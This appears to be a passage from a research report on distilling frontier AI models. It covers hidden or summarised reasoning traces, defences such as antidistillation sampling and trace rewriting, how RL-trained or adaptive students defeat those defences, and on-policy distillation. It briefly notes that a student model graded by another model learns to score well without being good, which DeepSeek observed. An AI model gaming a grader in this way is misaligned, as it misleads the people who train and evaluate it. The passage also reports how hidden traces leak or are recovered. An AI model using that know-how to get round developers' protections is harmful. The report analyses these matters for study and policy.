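It is weaker for skills that only closed models have. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examines tasks that a small student can't handle from its pretraining alone. On these tasks, the benefits of a stronger teacher could outweigh the capacity gap, partly because it supplied more usable training data. The researchers recommend first checking that distillation helps at all, then choosing the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially. Lambert himself thinks distillation from a frontier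 model is likely to be very useful when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which he says American developers are far ahead.

### From small students to a frontier rival

The students in these experiments had at most 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A larger student may be less sensitive to the choice of teacher. In Yang and colleagues' study, R1 trailed QwQ-32B by 3.4 points when teaching the smallest student and by only 0.3 when teaching the largest. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking remained a poor teacher even for the largest, so size alone doesn't remove the problem. The largest student had 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

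A frontier rival also starts ahead of these students because it probably has a reasoning model already, and it will follow SFT with extensive RL. Lambert argues that SFT on a teacher's outputs contributes a smaller share of final performance now that developers have scaled up RL. A chat model's 23-point gain on AIME therefore doesn't show how much the same traces would add to a model that has already had extensive RL.

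Nearly all these results also concern problems with short, checkable answers, while MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly wanted mostly coding and tool-use capabilities. A trace of such work includes commands, error messages and changes to files, and a wrong step can affect everything after it. It is unclear whether a thousand good examples would be as effective for this kind of work.

DeepSeek trained its student models on its own model's traces, OpenThoughts used open-weight teachers, and s1 could take Gemini's reasoning from the API. The biggest difference for an outside distiller now is access, because closed services usually hide the traces that made these experiments work.

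## When reasoning traces are hidden, summarised or altered

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Customers still receive the final answer as the model wrote it, so a distiller still gets the solution but not most of the working. Researchers have also proposed leaving traces visible but changing them so that a student model trained on them learns less.

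### What the developers show

OpenAI has hidden raw traces since September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. Google's API still returned Gemini's traces when Muennighoff and colleagues collected their data for s1, but Google moved to summaries during 2025. Anthropic has summarised Claude's traces since Claude 4, released in May 2025. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) still described summaries as the deployed defence for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

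Anthropic apparently also summarises what the model writes between tool calls in Claude Code, its programming tool. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a leak of the tool's source code revealed this. The leaked code could also silently add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions, which Libon and colleagues count as a defence against distillation.

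Summaries stop honest users from checking the steps they don't see. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) add in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a summary can leave out a key step or introduce a claim that wasn't in the original reasoning.

### What a student can learn from summaries

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models as teachers, with Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight Meta model with 3 billion weights, as the student. The paper calls the teachers' outputs "summaries" in one place and "traces" in another, but the student presumably saw summaries, since that is what these services return.

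The table gives the percentage of problems the student solved. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. For comparison, the last row gives results for the same student trained on full traces from a small open-weight model, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen with 7 billion weights.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
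| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Full traces from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | about 57 | 15.2 |

The GSM8K gain is large, but it is weak evidence about harder reasoning, because a grade-school problem takes only a few steps and a summary can include all of them. The student probably also had to learn how to set out a solution, since a model that solves under 1% of such easy problems is most likely failing to answer in the expected form.

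On MATH, the student scored only 1 to 5 points higher when trained on the commercial models' outputs than when trained on bare answers. Claude's outputs were barely more useful than full traces from the DeepSeek model, which is far weaker at maths. Either summarising removed much of Claude's advantage as a teacher, or the student was too small to learn more. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers had no full Claude traces.

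These students also stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious rival would continue with reinforcement learning (RL), which removes most of the difference. They directly compared two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one trained on an open-weight Qwen model's full traces and the other on material derived from its summaries and answers. After RL, both had improved by similar amounts. They report that material from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 also worked. They disclosed the results to all three companies, which approved publication.

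They attribute this to fine-tuning giving RL more successes to build on, much as CNAS describes. The training text therefore doesn't have to match the teacher's actual reasoning, as long as it leads the student to succeed sometimes.

This is good evidence that summaries offer little protection for school and competition mathematics, but weaker evidence that they offer little protection against a frontier rival. The student models that received both kinds of training had at most 3 billion weights, and a short summary probably loses much more when the original reasoning covers hours of work on a codebase.

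### Whether rivals obtain the full traces

Lambert believes that Chinese developers get full reasoning traces by extracting reasoning tokens from the API in ways the API's developer didn't intend, and that they use these tokens to build their fine-tuning data. He says the data would be very hard to train on without them.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports the agencies' claim that Zhipu distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. Zhipu could have done this with full traces, but also with summaries or worked answers.

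Sokhansanj took the opposite view in July 2026, saying there was no evidence that rivals obtain full traces. Anthropic later made unverified claims about Alibaba's collection of reasoning traces and about its own new safeguards, and both claims are evidence against his view. They would be odd if distillers had only ever received the summaries that every customer gets, unless Anthropic counts those summaries as reasoning too.

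Leaks are at least technically possible. Javaheri and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Panfilov, a member of their team, and others recovered closed models' hidden reasoning word for word. Some full traces have therefore probably reached rivals, though the public evidence doesn't show how many. The dispute also matters less if summaries work nearly as well as full traces after RL, a result that is in tension with Lambert's view that a distiller needs the original tokens.

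### Choosing words that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed showing the whole trace but choosing its tokens so that they make poor training data. The developer doesn't know what student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It also makes a second copy of the proxy, with weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. The teacher then draws each token $x$ with this probability:

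$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right), \qquad \hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{P'}(x) - \log p_P(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, $p_P$ and $p_{P'}$ are the probabilities from the proxy and its worsened copy, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift between them. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the proxy does, $\hat\Delta$ is positive. Savani and colleagues show that for small steps $\hat\Delta$ measures how much one step of training on that token would raise the proxy's loss on the task. The developer sets $\lambda$ to decide how much weight $\hat\Delta$ gets relative to the quality of the trace.

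Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 1 for the second token and 0 for the others, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. The teacher now writes the second token more often than the first. Over hundreds of tokens, such substitutions can mislead the reader as well as the student.

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They could make the student score lower after distillation than before it while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. When they instead made the traces worse by raising the sampling temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student's score dropped as far.

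This teacher solves about 87% of GSM8K problems without any defence, so even a score of 70% would give honest users more than twice as many wrong answers. The defence also degrades the text. One altered trace that Allouah and colleagues print, for a problem about aeroplane seats, turns into the word "raid" repeated over and over. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of an average altered trace had no meaningful content.

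The right strength, $\lambda$, is also hard to find. Hartman and colleagues used the same teacher and proxy models as Libon and colleagues, but their teacher solved only 38.6% of GSM8K problems at $\lambda = 0.08$, while Libon and colleagues' teacher stayed above 70% at higher values. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller proxy without changing $\lambda$, the teacher's score fell from 82% to 21%, and they had to roughly halve $\lambda$ to restore it.

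### Editing the trace afterwards

A developer can avoid damaging the answers by changing the reasoning trace only after the teacher model has finished responding. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this: instructing a language model to rewrite each trace, or using the gradients of a model's loss to search for changes that would harm a student model trained on the trace.

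Ma and colleagues' best result looks far better than antidistillation sampling. According to Allouah and colleagues, they reported that optimised rewriting cut a Llama student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's score rose slightly, from 88.8% to 91.6%. But when Allouah and colleagues examined the published rewritten traces, they found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and that 72% had five words or fewer. An honest user would get an answer with almost no explanation. A distiller would get nearly the same thing as by buying bare answers, which left the student at 3.4% in the test with commercial models. The result therefore mostly confirms that hiding the reasoning hurts a weak student.

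Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, keep more text. Their method reduces a finished trace to a skeleton of its main steps, merges some of them, and has the teacher turn the result back into prose. It copies the final answer unchanged, so accuracy can't fall. They report that the method reduces students' performance more than antidistillation sampling did and produces more natural prose. However, they took the idea from research on what makes teaching materials hard for people to learn from, and they instruct the teacher to use dense, formal language with few intermediate steps, so the method also works against people who read a trace to learn how to solve the problem.

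Hartman and colleagues instead delete the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work. Students did worse as the number of deletions rose, and the teacher's answers stayed the same. A model that judged coherence, fluency and completeness rated the original GSM8K traces 4.89 on average, compared with 3.12 after up to ten deletions and 1.06 after up to thirty. On MATH, where traces have more sentences, ten deletions lowered the rating only from 4.62 to 4.05.

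Another approach, DOGe, retrains the teacher's last layer to produce misleading traces. In Li and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, it preserved the teacher's accuracy but reduced the student's by only about 4%. Antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy by 38%, but also reduced the teacher's by 19%.

### When the student adapts

Most tests of these defences assume a distiller that trains on every trace equally and then stops. Allouah and colleagues instead treat the problem as a game between two players with opposite aims:

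$$\min_{\text{released traces}}\;\max_{\text{student's emphasis}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

The function $v(x,y)$ is the value of training on output $y$ for prompt $x$. The developer chooses what to release, but can't change the teacher's normal output too much without spoiling the product. The student then chooses which released traces to emphasise, but can't request more or rewrite them. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a capable distiller could recover.

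The game also suggests a cheaper defence, which they call product of experts. It draws each token from a blend of the teacher and a proxy student:

$$p(x) \propto p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\; p_P(x)^{\gamma}$$

If the teacher gives one token a probability of 90% and the proxy splits its probability evenly between that token and one other, setting $\gamma$ to 0.65 lowers the token's probability to about 68%. The defence makes the trace more like what a small model would have written, so a student can learn less from it. The defence doesn't need a worsened copy of the proxy.

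The teacher, proxy and student were the same models Savani and colleagues had used. Scores are percentages of problems solved, and the last column gives the time taken to generate traces relative to the undefended teacher's.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
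| GSM8K | product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6 |
| MATH | none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| MATH | product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers an ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. An adaptive student loses only 5 points for the same loss to the teacher. Few developers would accept that trade, especially if generating each answer took nearly three times as long. Product of experts takes less time, and its traces are more readable, judging by both the researchers' judge model and their printed examples. It also does slightly better against the adaptive student, but still lowers that student's accuracy by only 7 points while lowering the teacher's by nearly 6.

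The time penalty could be smaller for a frontier developer. The proxy in these tests had almost half as many weights as the teacher, and running the same proxy beside a model hundreds of times larger would add relatively little time. But a proxy that small might be a poor stand-in for the student a frontier rival would train.

Libon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing what the distiller is allowed to do. Under the original assumptions, antidistillation sampling cut the student's accuracy by about 40%. Allowing the distiller more requests reduced this loss to a few percent at the milder settings, and changing one feature of the API restored almost all the lost accuracy at every setting that kept the teacher's accuracy above 70%. A developer can't easily solve this by limiting requests, because a stronger defence gives honest users more wrong answers and the limit has to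 leave them room to ask again. Libon and colleagues estimated that a distiller with the same limit as those users would undo most of the damage.

Javaheri and colleagues found that RL had much the same effect. They altered traces at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. With the two weaker settings, a student with 500 million weights performed worse after fine-tuning, but the deficit almost disappeared after RL. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless to everyone.

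Editing reasoning traces may resist countermeasures better than altering how they are sampled. Hartman and colleagues tried two countermeasures against their deletions and report that neither helped the student much, while both helped against antidistillation sampling. But none of these studies tested the deletions on a student later trained with RL. Javaheri and colleagues also doubt that any defence can last if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They point out that a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and removing steps harms both.

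One suggestion is to look for defences that work across many requests instead of within one answer. Hartman and colleagues describe such a method, by Diao and colleagues. When different accounts send similar prompts, it links the random choices used to generate their answers. Each user sees normal text, but a distiller that pools answers from thousands of accounts presumably gets less variety than it paid for.

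### Altering answers only for suspects

The September advisory recommends that developers aim such measures at accounts they suspect of distillation. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise varying the responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct conclusions by different routes and making the style inconsistent. Developers can also switch these accounts to a weaker model without telling the users. For confirmed distillers, the agencies recommend altering the responses, again without notice.

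This spares most customers, but its effect on student models is uncertain. Earlier experiments found that scrambling sentences in a tenth of a trace made little difference, and that sixteen different answers to one question were as useful as answers to sixteen questions. Inconsistent style and varied reasoning could therefore do students little harm, or even help them. Answering with a weaker model should be more effective against a distiller that wants a skill only the strongest model has. It should be much less effective for competition mathematics, where cheap teacher models already do well.

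Secretly worsening answers harms customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. If a service had 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would give worse answers to about 50,000 honest customers, twice the number of fraudulent accounts. Secret changes could also mislead researchers who test models for safety, and the agencies say developers should tell these researchers and other outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes. In their advisory, they also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs so that the outputs reveal less about the model, but they acknowledge that stronger protection makes the model less accurate.

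Public evidence from real campaigns is limited. The main example is Zhipu's abandoned attempt to distill Fable, and Anthropic hasn't published the spoiled outputs or measured how a student trained on them would have performed.

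## Reinforcement learning, which a student must do for itself

A closed model that writes software well probably owes much of that skill to reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempted a huge number of tasks and a program scored the results. A distiller can buy the finished model's answers, but RL trains a student model on its own attempts, so a distiller that wants the same kind of improvement has to run RL itself.

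### One round of training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by RL alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The program rewarded correct answers, along with a set layout, and the training software compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

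$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

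Another model's attempts would be a poor replacement for the student's own. The student could imitate the successful ones, but that is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The failures would contain the other model's mistakes, and a student gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it rarely makes. DeepSeek's algorithm also limits each update by comparing a token's new probability with the one it had when the model wrote the attempt. The distiller usually can't see that earlier probability for text from a closed model.

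Even the student's own attempts soon go out of date, because each update changes how the student writes. The developer therefore has to keep generating new ones, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 updates. Developers typically discard old attempts, though *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned. An API customer never sees these attempts, but an intruder might find them if the developer had kept them.

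Generating attempts takes most of the computing. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory again for each one, whereas the update can process a finished attempt all at once. Scoring usually takes very little time. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation took 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and predicts a larger share for tasks with many steps.

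Such tasks can also be slow to score. DeepSeek says it did little RL on software engineering tasks for R1 because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and that as a result R1 was not much better at them than the earlier V3.

### How much the distilled start contributes

Lambert wrote in February that he had expected the controversy over distillation to fade, because the best models now need large-scale RL, in which a model must learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. He thought Chinese companies' published research showed that they were very good at RL despite their shortage of chips. In his later post, he described distilled text mainly as a way to teach a model some initial reasoning before RL, and expected its share of final performance to keep falling.

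Alibaba's Qwen3 models show how much RL can add after such a start. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba kept the initial fine-tuning small, using traces from its own QwQ-32B, to avoid limiting what the model could learn later. It then ran RL on only 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

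A developer may not need anyone else's traces. It can have its pretrained model attempt each problem many times and then fine-tune it on the successful attempts, or it can go straight to RL, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The table compares R1-Zero with R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained model. The middle column shows R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand starter traces, before any RL.

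| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after starter traces | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero nearly matched R1 in mathematics and beat it in science, but it followed instructions poorly, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed much of this in R1 with the starter traces, further fine-tuning and more RL.

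The middle column complicates Lambert's argument. A few thousand traces raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and everything DeepSeek did afterwards added 21 points. Without the traces, RL alone added 62 points. The share of performance that comes from the initial traces therefore depends partly on which training the developer does first. Starting with distilled traces can help a lot even if RL could eventually have replaced them.

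R1-Zero is also an imperfect test of what a developer can do without other companies' models. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to pretrain it contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't add them deliberately. American agencies allege that DeepSeek went further and distilled American models to train both V3 and R1. If DeepSeek's account is right, R1-Zero shows that RL can work without a purpose-made set of traces, but not that it would work as well on a model that had never seen closed-model text.

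### A better start and a better grader

CNAS argues that a better start makes RL itself more productive, and the formula for $A_i$ shows why. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the student learns nothing from them. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of a success among 16 attempts. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 81%. On hard problems, a good start can keep a developer from using most of its computing on attempts from which the student learns nothing. This matters more to a company that is short of chips.

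A closed model can also help during RL by grading work that no program can check. DeepSeek says reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. When a model does the grading, the student tends to find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek saw this happen and used such rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL. A more capable grader should be harder to exploit. CNAS says that China's industry for expert-written data and RL tasks is relatively underdeveloped, which gives Chinese developers more reason to use American models instead.

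According to Lambert, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation now takes place during RL and is becoming more important to performance. Lambert answered that graders in RL are too messy to give a large boost and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable that way.

Whether a developer could afford to use a closed model as the grader depends on the length of the task. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, having a closed model read them at $5 per million tokens would cost about $270,000, which a large developer could easily pay. At 1 million tokens per attempt, the cost would be about $27 million, excluding the grader's output. Lambert's objection is therefore strongest for long programming projects, where a developer would also most want a capable grader. A distiller could reduce the bill by having the closed model read only the finished code.

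Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. RL can't continue until the grades arrive, and a distiller using thousands of fake accounts can lose some at any time. For this reason, Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude inside a live RL run, even though Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers.

The distiller can avoid the problem by collecting grades in advance and training its own grader on them. For R1, DeepSeek trained a model to judge helpfulness using 66,000 pairs of answers, each of which its own V3 had judged four times. That is 264,000 judgements, not counting those for the pairs DeepSeek discarded. In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, only some of which were for grading. That is too few to repeat the process in full but would be a reasonable start. Lambert suggested that the exchanges might have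 been used to initialise an internal model, so he may be a little too confident that they would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

Many tasks don't need a closed grader. Alibaba used its own open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to grade Qwen3's responses against reference answers, which make grading easier.

### When the teacher scores every token

A developer that has the teacher's weights can give the student much more detailed feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher reads it, computing the probability it would have given to each token. Each token $y_t$ then gets its own score:

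$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is +0.7. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having every move graded. The method also takes little compute, because the smaller student writes the attempts and the teacher only reads them.

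Alibaba compared this method with RL on one of its smaller Qwen3 models, starting both runs from a version it had already fine-tuned on text from stronger models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning (RL) with a tenth of the computing, which at $3 per processor-hour cost about $5,400 instead of $54,000. Those figures exclude the cost of making the teacher, which was itself trained with RL, so the student got some of the benefit of that RL without repeating it.

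Other experiments also favour the method, though it can be unstable. Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, raised a similar student from 60% to 70% on AIME in about 150 steps. It estimated that further SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing, but it extrapolated the SFT result instead of doing the training. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a variant of on-policy distillation raised a student with 1.7 billion weights from 10% to over 41% on AIME in 150 updates, compared with about 25% using RL. But on a set of logic puzzles, the ordinary version collapsed midway through training.

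### Combining several RL-trained teachers

Developers now use on-policy distillation to combine skills from separate RL runs, since training one model on everything at once can make it worse at some tasks as it improves at others. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a version they developed at Xiaomi. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, then trained three copies of it with RL, each in a single subject. These three then taught a fourth copy, the student. The table shows the share of the gap between the student and each teacher that each method closed.

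| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on all three subjects together | 89% | 91% | 84% |
| SFT on the teachers' text | 81% | 101% | 65% |
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |

SFT on the teachers' text is the closest to what an API customer can do, and it did worst on software engineering, even though the student had advantages that a customer lacks. It could learn from the teachers' complete attempts and had started out identical to them. The 65% is rough, because each model attempted every software task only once and SFT's score on the test itself was less than 5 percentage points from that of on-policy distillation. Still, it suggests that copying text works less well for long programming tasks than for following instructions.

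Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, which matched or beat its specialist teachers on most tests. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use forms of on-policy distillation, and the teachers are usually versions of the developer's own model. This supports Lambert's view of the later stages of training. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Zhipu are among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report on distillation campaigns, but their published methods for these later stages rely on RL they ran themselves.

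### What the weights file adds

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token of text that the student wrote, which a closed API doesn't provide. Black-box methods have to use written grades or an extra model instead. Someone with the weights can compute the teacher's probabilities for any text, as often as they like.

But stolen weights wouldn't necessarily make a good teacher. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, which was much larger and better at mathematics but wrote differently from the student. Before distillation, the student scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME. The original teacher had raised that score to 65.3%, but Qwen3-235B lowered it to 51.6%. In another version that used Qwen3-235B's 64 most probable tokens at each position, the score fell below 1%.

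A thief could try to reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning its own model on the stolen model's text, much as Alibaba did with Qwen3's smaller models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the student copies only the changes that later training made to the teacher's probabilities. That requires the teacher's weights from both before and after that training, so stealing only the finished weights wouldn't be enough. Running a large teacher beside the student also takes a lot of computing power. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four engineering problems in training a 250-billion-weight model with twelve teachers. One is that if the teachers share the student's processors, the software has to swap them in and out at every step, which delays training.

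Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid doing this RL, because the model already has whatever its developer's RL taught it. A distiller has to assemble its own problems and graders and find enough chips to generate millions of attempts. Alibaba needed fewer than 4,000 problems for one round of RL in mathematics, but its general RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring rules. RL for software engineering also requires environments in which the model can safely run code.

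The thief would need similar tasks and graders to improve the stolen model further, because the weights file contains neither. But it would waste far fewer attempts, because it would start from a model that already solves many hard problems. Any specialists it trained from that model would also start out identical, as they did when Ma and colleagues' method worked.

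## How much of the teacher's capability the student recovers

The first well-known attempts to copy a chatbot from its answers, in 2023, recovered much less of the teacher's capability than they seemed to. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning a Meta model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The data and training cost less than $600. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

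Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such students more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters considered about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students closed little or none of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT on tests of knowledge, programming and other skills. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists, which raters who didn't check the content mistook for ability.

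Students improved a lot at answering factual questions when they trained on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers to similar questions, but training on the broad collection of conversations left them no better or slightly worse. A stronger starting model helped more than extra imitation data, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to work on pretraining.

Later students start from much stronger pretrained models. Their training text often includes the teacher's reasoning, and many developers then train the students further with RL. They also use far more text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 samples came to about 4 billion tokens, over 25 times as many as in the largest 2023 dataset. But narrow skills are still the easiest to copy. Phi-1, for example, gained most from exercises that looked like its test.

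### Distillation as a saving in computing power

Epoch, an AI research organisation, estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power across a broad range of skills, and with much less still on narrow ones. It calls the evidence patchy and its conclusion a weak guess.

The evidence for narrow skills comes from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Epoch estimates that matching their GPQA scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would take at least a hundred times as much. Epoch says in a note that the models learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The result is therefore more relevant to API customers than Epoch implies, at least those who can get reasoning traces.

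Epoch gives two examples for broad skills. The first is Olmo 3, which it says outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation because the Allen Institute combined distillation with many other improvements. That limit might be too low if the comparison included models such as Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models, which had also learned from stronger models.

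Epoch's second example is OpenAI's mini models. Epoch infers from their speed that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the full models, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Votes tend to overstate capability, as Alpaca showed, and Epoch acknowledges that the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts. OpenAI also has full access to its own teachers, unlike an outsider distilling a closed model. Savings in weights are also hard to compare with savings in training tokens, because a small model can be cheap to run but expensive to develop.

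Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Like Lambert, it expects rivals to need their own large-scale RL. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap, but thinks it probably makes the gap several times smaller.

### What the saving is worth in months

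Suppose a rival has a tenth of a frontier company's computing power, and distillation lets it manage with a third of what it would otherwise need. The tenfold gap then shrinks to an effective gap of 3.3. If the computing power used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, the time the rival is behind is:

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})}$$

This gives 17 months for a tenfold gap and 9 months for a 3.3-fold gap. At that growth rate, a threefold saving is worth about eight months, whatever the original gap.

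The observed lag is even shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. One likely reason is that training methods improve and become known, so the rival needs less computing than the frontier company did to reach the same level. If new methods cut the computing needed to a third each year and the rival learns them immediately, the frontier advances as if its computing power grew fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold.

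| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap | Lag if only computing grows | Lag if shared methods also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| Twofold | 5-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| Threefold | 3.3-fold | 9 months | 5 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7-fold | 4 months | 2 months |

The five-month figure is close to the observed lag, but that doesn't confirm the threefold saving. A company with 30% of the frontier's computing power and no distillation would have the same lag.

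The gap between two training runs may also be smaller than tenfold, because Epoch's figure covers companies' total spending, most of which goes to experiments. Followers benefit from knowing what is possible. After OpenAI announced o1, several other developers released reasoning models within months, and Epoch says some of them used several times less training compute.

### How far behind the students are

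Epoch measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows this pattern:

$$\text{result} = \sigma\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

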